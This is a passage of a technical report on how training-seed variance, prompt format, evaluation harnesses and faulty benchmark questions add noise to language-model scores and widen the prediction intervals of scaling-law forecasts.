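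Larger models provide similar evidence. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training with 4-bit numbers, which save compute but add rounding errors. To learn how large a difference had to be to be meaningful, they ran their baseline recipe three times at each of two sizes, 8 billion and about 30 billion parameters, using 1 trillion tokens per run. Final losses at the same size differed by at most 0.064%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best and worst of the three scores differed by about 3 points at each size, which was 9.8% of the best score for the smaller model and 6.3% for the larger.

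The range of three draws from a bell curve averages 1.7 standard deviations, so a range of 3 points suggests a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. By comparison, the binomial standard error on MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions is less than half a point. Agrusa and colleagues warn that three runs may understate the true spread. But their baseline rounds some numbers up or down at random during training, which adds a source of randomness that ordinary training does not have.

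The variation between these repeats limits how well the two-step method of forecasting can work. If the loss is about 2, a 0.06% difference is 0.0012, which changes the accuracy by only 0.2 points on a sigmoid with a slope of 1.5. A forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly could still miss the MMLU-Pro score by 2 points because of differences between runs that barely affect the loss.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can be noisier still. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds, which changed the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger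 than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured in single runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training noise as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, but this compares the range across runs with the half-width of an interval. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds is about two and a half times as large. That standard deviation comes from only three runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give it a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The study is also a company preprint about a single configuration, so it supports the claim that fine-tuning noise can exceed sampling noise but provides little evidence of how often it does.

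One change in how a model answers can lower its whole score. The model that scored 68.7% left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. In one comparison between seeds, the share of true statements in a logic test that the model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true". Its results on the false and undecidable statements stayed the same. A test with ten times as many such questions would have shown the same drop.

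### Runs that fall into two groups

Two scores near 76 and one near 69 might be ordinary scatter, or the third run might have had a kind of failure that affects a fixed share of runs. Three runs are too few to tell which. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained enough models to see the whole distribution. In one experiment they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that mostly failed.

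As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs rose more gradually, except for a sudden change at the depth where success first became possible. Someone who trains one model per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough with one seed and steady improvement with another, even with the same recipe. A forecaster who fits a curve to single runs in a model ladder may be fitting random variation between seeds.

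Zhao and colleagues' experiment on MMLU is closer to real language models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not produce valid answer letters. With 10%, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the models scored around or above chance. A model three times as large had no cluster near zero at the 10% mixture.

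A mean and a standard deviation describe such results badly. If a share π of runs succeed with an average score of μ₁ and the rest average μ₀, then

$$\text{mean} = \pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0, \qquad SD \ge \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\lvert\mu_1-\mu_0\rvert.$$

If half the runs score 0% and half score 30%, the mean is 15% and the standard deviation is 15 points. No run scores near 15%, and the usual 95% interval is −14% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues instead recommend separately predicting the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell as models grew over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the scores of successful runs kept improving.

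The clusters do not seem to come from all-or-nothing scoring. When Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers instead, the runs still formed separate groups, and the probability that a single-peaked distribution would look so divided was below 0.001. The split did not show in the overall training loss of the same 80 runs, which formed one smooth peak.

The importance of this for large models is less clear. The addition models were tiny, and resetting two layers of a trained network differs from retraining it from scratch. The MMLU models that failed had not learned the answer format, so ranked classification, which always selects one of the options, would probably have given them about 25% instead of zero. The clusters also appeared near the point where a skill first becomes learnable, and the larger Qwen model had passed that point.

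Increasing model size does not always remove the clusters, though. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on English sentences whose questions fitted two grammatical rules, then tested them on sentences where only one rule gave the right answer. With one training mixture, three-layer models formed a single group scoring around 70%. The six-layer models applied a rule consistently, so most scored 100%, while the few that had learned the wrong rule scored 0%. Such a split seems most likely for skills that models are only beginning to acquire, and capability forecasts often concern those skills.

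Ordinary pretraining can also occasionally fail. Among the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both were among the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the largest size, and both had spikes in training loss. Statistics of the parameters, such as their average magnitude and variance, began to diverge from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. Even so, predicting the final score reliably from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

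A few repeats will often miss failures of this kind. If one run in five fails, all three runs in a set of three will succeed 51% of the time, and all ten in a set of ten will succeed 11% of the time. A forecaster who trains a small model three times and finds a standard deviation of half a point may have measured only the variation among successful runs, without knowing that some runs fail.

### Checkpoints as a cheap substitute

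Repeated training is expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a measure of training noise that needs only one run. They trained 20 further models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. For each benchmark, they averaged the scores of each run's last 20 checkpoints to smooth out short-term fluctuations, then calculated the standard deviation of these averages within each set of ten. They compared the results with a single run's checkpoint noise, which is the standard deviation of its last 20 checkpoint scores.

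Benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also had high noise from other sources. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights (an R² of 0.82), 86% of the variation in noise from data order, and 95% of the variation in fluctuations over the whole training run. Heineman and colleagues therefore use checkpoint noise as their general measure of training noise. Measuring it requires no extra training because developers save checkpoints anyway. They also relate it to forecast errors and reduce it by averaging.

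Checkpoint noise and seed noise are not interchangeable, even though they are highly correlated across benchmarks. Both are measured as the standard deviation divided by the average score, so a benchmark with very low scores tends to rank high on both, whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. Averaging removes most of the checkpoint noise from the seed measurement, so the noise in a single final score combines both kinds. If each had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and they were independent, the final score's standard deviation would be √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points.

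The learning rate may also matter. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models' internal representations changed less between successive checkpoints as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Late checkpoints could therefore have similar scores even if a run with another seed would have ended with a very different score. Checkpoints of one run share their initial weights and almost all their training history, so they cannot reveal a second cluster of outcomes. In the grammar experiment, for instance, the last 20 checkpoints of a successful run might all have scored 100% while another seed led to 0%.

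A useful estimate of the noise also requires more than a few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and checked whether the noise in each subset was within 20% of the noise in all 30. On ARC-Challenge, subsets of five met this standard 44% of the time and subsets of 20 met it 98% of the time. The 98% figure overstates how reliable 20 checkpoints are, because each subset contains two-thirds of the checkpoints it is compared against. On MMLU, subsets of 20 met the standard only 54% of the time.

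Checkpoint noise includes variation that the binomial formula misses. Heineman and colleagues report that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has little statistical noise but large differences between checkpoints. This could happen if a model's tendency to answer "yes" drifts during training, changing many answers together.

### One run per model

Single runs are normal even in research on fairly small models. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding web addresses to the training text of models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*). They ran each experiment once because of the cost, though they argue that the variance should be low. Their main comparison found an average gain of 1.0 point across ten tasks. Repeating runs to detect a small effect soon becomes impractical. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate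 that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference with 90% probability would take about 40 seeds for each recipe.

Repeating a frontier training run would double the largest item in a project's compute budget and probably produce a model no better than the first. The developer could instead spend that compute on a larger model or a longer run. Ladder models take much less compute to repeat. Training the whole ladder of Bhagia and colleagues ten times would have used less than a tenth of the combined compute of its two target models. A developer can therefore measure how much seed noise affects the fitted curve, but usually has only one run of the model whose score the curve is meant to predict.

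Nobody has published enough repeated runs to show whether training noise shrinks as models grow. In Agrusa and colleagues' three-run repeats, the larger model had a narrower relative range than the smaller one on MMLU (0.9% against 2.2%) and on MMLU-Pro, but a wider one on programming (6.8% against 5.6%). The two models also had different architectures and training data. Applying a 7-billion-parameter model's standard deviation to a much larger model assumes that their noise is similar, and could overstate or understate the larger model's noise.

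Released models add uncertainty because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow pretraining, each with its own seed. If the stages' effects on the score are independent, their variances add. A developer who repeats one of these later stages, which take less compute than pretraining, and releases the best version also raises the published score above the recipe's average. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points from the Greek experiment, that would be 3.7 points, enough to make an unbiased forecast of the average look too low.

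## Prompt format, test harness and faulty questions

A finished model has fixed parameters, but its score still depends on how the tester presents the questions. The table shows one question in three layouts.

| Layout | Text the model receives | How the software finds the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) helium Answer: | Compares the loss on "A", "B", "C" and "D" |
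| Numbers | QUESTION - Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? [1] oxygen [2] carbon dioxide [3] nitrogen [4] helium ANSWER - | Compares the loss on "1", "2", "3" and "4" |
| Completion | Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? Answer: | Compares the loss on "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen" and "helium" |

A person who knows the answer would get it right in every layout, but a model may choose carbon dioxide in one and oxygen in another. The letter and number layouts differ only in labels, capitalization and punctuation. The completion layout is a different task because the prompt leaves out the options, so the model cannot compare them. Format variance includes both kinds of change.

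### Layout and wording

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurements of how prompt format affects scores. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing the capitals in field names, the separators after them, the spacing and the labels on options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and subtracted the worst score from the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests).

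The range of ten draws from a bell curve averages 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between layouts. Sclar and colleagues treated each task as having 1,000 questions, for which the binomial standard error is at most 1.6 points, so on a typical task the choice of layout caused more variation in the score than the draw of questions did.

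In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, they evaluated over 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed the models' rankings as well as their scores.

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to prompt changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst scores within each group of changes, averaged over the benchmarks.

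| Model | Typos and word spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 16.6 | 3.2 |

The padding and paraphrase columns are closest to format variance, since testers don't put typos in their prompts on purpose. In those columns, most of the larger models do much better than Llama 3.1 8B, and paraphrase barely changes the scores of several. Sensitivity to the choices a careful tester might make has probably shrunk, but it is hard to say by how much. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, but that was over 320 layouts, and a range over that many will be wider than a range over a few paraphrases, even if the model is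 equally sensitive to both. Romanou and colleagues, however, call the sensitivity of frontier models qualitatively similar to that of smaller ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Two of their other results need more caution. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but the ranking changes even if only two models with close scores swap places. They also split the variance of right and wrong answers as Wang does, with prompt variants in place of random seeds. The prompt accounted for about half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each variant only once, so these shares include any randomness in the answers and are upper limits on the prompt's share.

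### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring software. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had another model judge whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On MATH, where the conventional software already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, the two scoring methods gave similarly stable results.

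Human annotators checked a sample of these answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 52%, yet the overall score varied little between templates, so many changes from right to wrong must have been offset by changes from wrong to right. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also points to scoring as a cause, because in 140,000 answers from four models, much of the accuracy difference between formats depended on whether the software could extract an answer.

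A ladder forecast cannot easily adopt this remedy, because small models that have only been pretrained rarely write answers clear enough for a judge to assess. Ranked classification compares the model's probabilities for the answer options, as did the conventional scoring that made Gemma-2 look so erratic. However, Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so a ladder may be less fragile than Gemma-2 was.

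### Letters or full answers on MMLU

In MMLU's usual letter layout, the model picks the letter of an answer. Madaan and colleagues also tried a completion layout, which scores the model on the text of each answer. Their ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 37.5% with completion but scored at about chance with letters. Completion scores also rose far more steadily during training. The rank correlation between checkpoint order and score, which is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before, was 0.95 for completion and 0.09 for letters.

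When a 13-billion-parameter model was trained for longer, its letter score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and afterwards stayed above its completion score. The fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% when answering with a letter and 60.6% when completing the question without seeing the options. The completion score is probably lower because some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make little sense without the options.

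The two formats give curves of different shapes. Letter scores from the first 700 billion tokens of the 13-billion-parameter run would have given a forecaster an almost flat line, with no sign of the jump. Completion scores would have given a usable trend, but towards a different final score from the letter format's. A perfect forecast of Llama 3 70B's completion score would have missed its letter score by 18.1 points, about 50 times the binomial standard error on MMLU's 14,042 questions.

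Madaan and colleagues recommend the completion format for comparing small training runs, partly because scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. That correlation is high enough to rank models roughly, but too low to convert one score into the other very precisely. The typical conversion error is √(1 − 0.92²), or 39% of the standard deviation between models. If letter scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the error would be about 6 points.

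Instruction tuning does not guarantee that a model can answer multiple-choice questions by letter. In one comparison in *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, four instruction-tuned models scored above 60% with the completion format but close to chance with the letter format. In many of its other comparisons, however, the letter format gave slightly higher scores.

### Why a chosen format acts as a bias

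In practice, the tester picks one prompt format for the whole benchmark, so the answers can shift together. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, for instance, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. If the typos had changed answers independently on all 14,042 questions, the scores with and without typos would typically have differed by at most 0.6 points. Adding questions or repeating runs in the same format doesn't reduce a shared shift. Wang lists prompt formatting among the sources of answer-sampling noise, which would be right if the software drew a new format for every question, because the effects would then average out over a long test.

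What the shift does to a forecast depends on whether the small models had it too. Let *b_L*(*k*) be the number of points by which using format *k* for the ladder raises the forecast, and *b_T*(*j*) the number of points by which format *j* raises the target's score, both relative to an average over plausible formats. The format then adds

$$b_L(k) - b_T(j)$$

to the error. If the tester keeps the format (*j* = *k*) and it shifts both by the same amount, the two terms cancel, and even a badly chosen format does no harm to the forecast. If the tester changes the format, the error contains the whole difference between the two formats on the target. For Llama 3 70B that was 18.1 points.

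Cancellation with a fixed format is usually only partial. If the format effects have standard deviation τ, and *r* is the correlation between the ladder's effect and the target's, the typical error from a fixed format is

$$\tau\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With τ at 2.4 points, this is 1.1 points for *r* = 0.9 and 3.0 points for *r* = 0.2. Changing to an unrelated format would give 3.4 points, so a fixed format helps little when the correlation is low.

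Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that helped one model did not reliably help another, even within one family. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, another layout in 14% of cases put the other model ahead by at least 2 points. The rate was the same for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which come from different families. The rate also depends on how close the models are in ability, so it is not a direct estimate of *r*. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier research in which the best order of worked examples for one model was often not the best for another. Models trained with a single recipe may agree more, but a developer would have to test the ladder in several formats to find out.

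In the earlier split of a forecast's miss into three parts, a change of format belongs to *f* − *s*, the method's own error, rather than *s* − *y*, the noise in the target's score. Counting it as noise would excuse a mismatch that the forecaster could have avoided by specifying the format and testing the ladder in it. A forecaster outside the company may be unable to find out which format the developer will publish, in which case the prediction interval should allow for that uncertainty.

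Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats. This measures the spread, and the average over formats is arguably a better estimate of the model's ability than any single score. But the average is a different quantity from the published score. For Llama 3 70B, the average of the letter and completion scores is 69.7%, about 9 points from either. With τ at 2.4 points, even a perfect forecast of the average over formats would typically miss the score in one format by 2.4 points. That is less than the 3.4 points from fitting in one format and being tested in an unrelated one. A forecaster who knows the format in advance, and has reason to think *r* is above 0.5, can expect a smaller error from using that format alone.

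### One model in two harnesses

For an agent, the harness can matter far more than punctuation in the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026 its organiser, the non-profit ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, but these scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

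| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such gaps can arise, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of dropping messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model deserved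 a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra go in the same direction.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same simple conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Neither gives the one correct score, so a forecast has to name the harness it uses. Converting between them afterwards would not have worked well. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives 87.7%, well below the measured 98.6%. Part of the gap could come from differences in the games, because Sol's gain is from the public set and Astra's scores are from a semi-private one.

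The harness also changed the apparent size of the advance between models. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the increase was 54.9 points instead of 92.1. A forecast of 60% for Astra would have been nearly right in the Standard harness and 40 points too low in the other. Agent harnesses also affect SWE-bench forecasts, though the tools and tasks are different.

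### Questions that mark correct answers wrong

Even with a fixed format and harness, some questions cannot measure what they are meant to. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these tasks in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. The most common flaw was a hidden test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

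That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, scores would level off at 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that OpenAI gives as the state of the art at the time. A sigmoid with its upper limit fixed at 100% would then forecast too much progress.

Flaws of this kind are hard to detect in small models because their effect grows with ability. If a random share φ of the questions is faulty and every model fails them, a model that would score *s* on a sound test scores (1 − φ)*s* instead. With φ at 16.4%, a model that would score 10% loses 1.6 points, and one that would score 95% loses 15.6. Faulty questions therefore bias a forecast from small models to a strong one, unless the fitted curve happens to have the right ceiling.

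The ceiling is not firm, however, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning drew on release notes that described the parameter the hidden test required. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark during training. This contamination raises scores while strict tests lower them, and nobody knows how far the two effects will offset each other for a future model.

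OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the share at 34.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks on either count. By the engineers' count, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are lenient enough to accept an incomplete fix, or if it guesses or remembers an unstated requirement. The audit of SWE-bench Verified could have missed most lenient tests because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

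Correcting a benchmark also creates a difficulty for anyone who has already forecast its scores. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems on this mathematics benchmark. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, together 42% of the original 350. If every error had made the software reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.

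The corrections raised scores for all models and left their ranking broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's announcements in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. They therefore had little effect on forecasts of which model would lead, but they made forecasts of scores unreliable, because a model tested on the old version in May and on the new one in July would appear to have improved without any change to its parameters. Epoch has since published scores on the new version for some older models, so a forecaster can refit the curve to those instead of mixing the two versions.

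## How noise sets the width of a forecast's interval

Noise in the scores of small models shifts and tilts the line a developer fits to them, and noise in the target model's score adds to the forecast's error. If the true trend is a straight line, there is an exact formula for the combined effect.

### The variance of an extrapolated line

Suppose *n* models have scores *yᵢ* at positions *xᵢ*, where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and the scores follow a straight line plus independent noise with variance σ². The least-squares line passes through the average point (*x̄*, *ȳ*) with slope *b̂*, so the forecast for a target at *x₀* is

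$$\hat y_0 = \bar y + \hat b\,(x_0-\bar x), \qquad \hat b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)\,y_i}{S}, \qquad S=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The average *ȳ* has variance σ²/*n*. The slope is a weighted sum of the scores, so its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to σ²/*S*. Errors in the average and the slope are uncorrelated, so their variances add, with the slope's multiplied by the squared distance to the target. The target's own score contributes another σ²:

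$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y_0-y_0)=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{S}\right).$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from noise in the target, and the other two terms come from noise in the fitted data. Only the last term grows with the distance extrapolated.

Suppose a forecaster has scores for five models, trained with 10¹⁹, 10¹⁹·⁵, 10²⁰, 10²⁰·⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP, and wants to predict the score at 10²³ FLOP. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. Then *x̄* is 20, *S* is 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, and the target lies 3 units from the average. The bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 9/2.5 = 4.8, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of √4.8, or about 2.2 points. If the forecaster knows the noise's standard deviation, for instance from repeated training runs, the 95% interval is ±4.3 points.

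A forecaster who estimates the noise from the scatter of the same five points needs a wider interval. Fitting the line uses two of the five pieces of information, and an estimate based on the remaining three is often much too low. To allow for this, the forecaster replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 3.18, from Student's *t* distribution, which gives about ±7 points. Keeping 1.96 would produce an interval that contains the target's score only about 86% of the time.

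The forecast is also a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights of −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 from the smallest model to the largest. If the largest model scores one point too high by chance, the forecast rises by 1.4 points. If the smallest model scores one point too high, the line flattens and the forecast falls by one point. The table shows the effect of some changes to the example.

| Change | Bracket | Standard deviation, points | 95% interval, noise known |
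|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| Target at 10²² FLOP | 2.8 | 1.7 | ±3.3 |
| Target at 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.2 | 3.3 | ±6.6 |
| Four runs of each small model | 1.95 | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| One extra model at 10²² FLOP | 2.4 | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| No noise in the target's score | 3.8 | 1.9 | ±3.8 |

Three more runs of every small model would take about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the compute of the extra model, and would narrow the interval slightly more. But the extra model would also test whether the line continues for another factor of ten, which repeat runs cannot do. Removing all noise from the target's score would barely narrow the interval, because most of the variance comes from the ladder.

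The balance reverses for a target within the range of the fitted models. At 10²⁰·⁵ FLOP the bracket is 1.3, and the target's own noise makes up more than three quarters of it. Forecasts from a large collection of public models can be closer to this case. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% prediction intervals for scores from a public leaderboard with hundreds of models. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores around the curve, and little came from uncertainty about the curve's parameters. That scatter probably includes real differences between models, so more careful testing would not remove all of it.

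### A bend that the small models do not show

The formula assumes that the true trend is a straight line. Suppose the trend in the example instead bends slightly downward, so that scores fall below a straight line by 0.5 × (*x* − 20)² points. Across the five small models, the best-fitting line would deviate from this curve by at most 0.25 points, too little to detect under 1 point of noise. At 10²³ FLOP the bend lowers the score by 4.5 points, so the forecast would be 4.25 points too high on average. The "95%" interval of ±4.3 points would contain the score only about half the time.

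Some of the error in real forecasts seems to come from the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaced the usual logistic curve with a neural network trained on public models' results, and the average error over 66 tasks fell from 3.56% to 1.99%. The network also had more information, including the model's accuracy earlier in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shape.

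If the floor *E* of a power law for loss is known, subtracting it from the loss and taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, and the formula applies. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates the widening uncertainty with a band around the extrapolated loss, assuming both a fixed floor and a correct power law. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, because a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the small models about as well as a lower floor with a gentler slope.

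### Noise that the models share

Noise that affects several models at once breaks the assumption of independence. If all five small models in the example score a point too high for a common reason, the forecast rises by one point, because the weights add up to 1. If the target shares the shift, as it largely does when an easy set of questions raises every score, the two effects cancel. If only the two largest small models share an error, perhaps because they ran on different hardware, that error is multiplied by their combined weight of 2.2. With 1 point of noise in each score, the standard deviation of the forecast error would then rise from 2.2 to about 2.7 points.

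The scatter around the line shows little of the error that all the scores share. Five scores that are all a point too high lie just as close to a straight line as five correct ones. A forecaster who estimates the noise from that scatter will miss the shared error and publish an interval that is too narrow, unless the target score has the same shift.

### Small models near chance

The formula also assumes equal noise at every point, which fails badly when small models are guessing. On a four-choice test, Cai and colleagues fix the bottom of the sigmoid at 25%, and at zero for open-ended questions. To turn a sigmoid between 25% and 100% into a straight line, one rescales the accuracy *p* and takes log odds:

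$$q=\frac{p-0.25}{0.75}, \qquad z=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Near an accuracy of 62.5%, the middle of the sigmoid, 1 point of noise changes *z* by about 0.05. Near 27%, it changes *z* by about 0.5. If a model scores 24% by bad luck, its *z* is undefined because the score is below the floor. Scores near the floor therefore carry little information about the slope.

If the three smallest models in the example scored so close to chance that their scores were useless, only the two models at 10²⁰·⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP would be left. The bracket in the formula would rise from 4.8 to 42, and the 95% interval would widen to about ±13 points even if the noise were known. If the noise were unknown, the forecaster could not calculate an interval, because a line fits any two points exactly and the fit therefore can't be used to estimate the noise. The forecast's dependence on just two scores would be hard to see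 in a plot of all five.

### A published interval fifty times too narrow

The Chinchilla scaling law had the opposite problem, an interval that looked far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in 2022 after training more than 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. It uses the power law with a floor that Bhagia and colleagues later applied to task loss. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent *a*, which describes how fast the best number of parameters grows with compute.

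In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of these models from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the curve again. Their estimate of *a* was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so by their calculation an interval as narrow as the published one would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

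The cause was a fault in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann's team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, refitting to each resampled copy of the data. They averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop before it reached the best fit. The estimates barely moved from their starting values in every resampled copy, so they agreed closely regardless of the data. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

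The interval was for a parameter, not a future score, but the mistake also affected extrapolations. The original fit put the optimal ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit puts it close to 20, the ratio the team had used to train its own Chinchilla model. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was compatible with the data.

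Rounding caused a separate error. The paper printed one exponent as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that for a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, this raises the part of the loss that depends on data by about 13%, which adds 0.04 to the total loss. On the hypothetical sigmoid with a slope of 1.5, that would shift the accuracy by 6 points.

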